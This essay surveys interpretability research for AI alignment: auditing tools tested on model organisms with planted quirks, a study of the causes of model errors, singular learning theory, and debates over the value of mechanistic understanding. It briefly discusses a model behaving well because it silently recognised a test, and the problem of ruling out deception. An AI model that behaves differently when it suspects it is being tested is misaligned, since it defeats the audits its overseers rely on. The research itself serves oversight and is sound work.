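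None of the internal tools in AuditBench traced a circuit. Besides steering vectors and SAEs, they included the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into predicted tokens, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. So the results are poor for several ways of reading activations, but they don't show whether tracing circuits would be useful.

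The results may also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Most tools still detected the quirk much more easily in some of these models than in others. Detection was often harder when the researchers mixed the quirk into the original preference training, which is probably closer to how unwanted behaviour arises in practice. It was usually much harder still when models learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers.

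Poorly made test models can also make a tool look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Both success and failure in an auditing game are therefore uncertain evidence about a tool's value for real models.

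### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, avoided this problem by studying mistakes and oddities that models already had. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function that returns a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The input names "max" and "min" had apparently misled the model. When the researchers changed them to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

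An AI agent found thousands of such cases and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. A second agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could also consult an activation oracle, an SAE or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None of the three improved its predictions. The result was the same for two target models and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus.

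The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. An auditor can often find a planted quirk by looking for a concept that has no reason to be there, but this does not work when the cause is an ordinary feature of the prompt.

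This is some of the best recent support for the necessity argument, though it is indirect. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case researchers would need weights or circuits. But they also suggest that better tools might find the causes in activations, and they did not test circuit tracing. They excluded steering and patching because using them comes close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict.

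The study's black-box method, which edited prompts and sampled new answers without access to the model's internals, identified the causes for about $1–2 per investigation. The researchers acknowledge that this is impossible in some of the cases that matter most, such as when auditors want to know whether a model behaved well because it silently recognised a test. That would require a matching prompt that the model is sure to take for real use, which is hard to write.

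### Confidence from a theory of learning

Researchers in singular learning theory agree with much of the case against relying on tests, but they look for the explanation in the training process. If a theory could predict which solutions training selects, it would apply to models nobody has trained yet, whereas a circuit can only be traced once the network exists.

In 2026, researchers from Timaeus, the main organisation applying singular learning theory to alignment, and from the UK AI Security Institute founded Resolution, a nonprofit first called Sequent. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland. They want principled reasons to believe that good behaviour in training and tests will continue in situations developers cannot control. They think AI companies' experimental methods are unlikely to provide such reasons before someone trains a superintelligent system.

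The founders hope to prove that certain training methods would converge on safe behaviour under stated assumptions, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. They do not expect a complete theory of deep learning or a proof that any particular network is safe, and they describe their projects as bets that could all fail.

The founders also acknowledge that singular learning theory might supply the "knobs", such as when in training to intervene, "but not the settings for those knobs", meaning what the model's behaviour should be. In the work on reward models, for example, researchers used susceptibilities to work out how to reweight the training data, but the target came from a benchmark. The founders hope to get the settings from scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. In debate, for example, AI systems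 argue against each other to help a judge reach the right answer. Learning theory would help by predicting whether practical training can reach the safe outcomes that such methods allow in principle.

Resolution has a grant of up to $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, made up of a $108 million base and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. This is a large investment in an approach whose central predictions remain untested in large models. The theory does not yet establish whether an honest or a deceptive solution would be simpler, and in Pythia-1B the learning coefficient poorly tracked the growth of a known circuit. Resolution says it may also find evidence of why alignment is hard.

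### Where the positions conflict

The clearest disagreement is over whether people will ever understand the mechanisms of a frontier model well enough to rely on that understanding. Hendrycks and Hiscott advise planning on the assumption that they will not. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* treats success as uncertain but valuable enough to justify a large bet. Neither small models with simple circuits nor the failures of SAEs can settle this.

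Researchers also disagree about how to measure progress. Google DeepMind wants to judge even ambitious work by its results on practical tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical forum post, replies that this favours whatever beats a black-box method, whether or not it produces understanding. Defenders of ambitious work would rather test whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Both kinds of test are useful, but they can give opposite results, because a correct explanation may offer no practical advantage yet and a steering vector may be useful without explaining anything.

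Other claims are easier to reconcile. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that developers can monitor and influence models without understanding their circuits, but this does not show that developers can rule out deception that way. The defence of ambitious interpretability itself lists singular learning theory as a promising route to explaining generalisation. Researchers could also check a theory of training against an account of the finished network, and vice versa.

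Some studies already combine the approaches. Makelov and colleagues used known attention heads to derive a direction. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used the refined learning coefficient to decide where to look for a new circuit.

Developers could divide the work in a similar way. A probe can score every response. Attribution graphs take too much skilled work to use on every response, or on thousands of alarms a day, but a team could use them on a few dozen alarms to learn what the probe is responding to.
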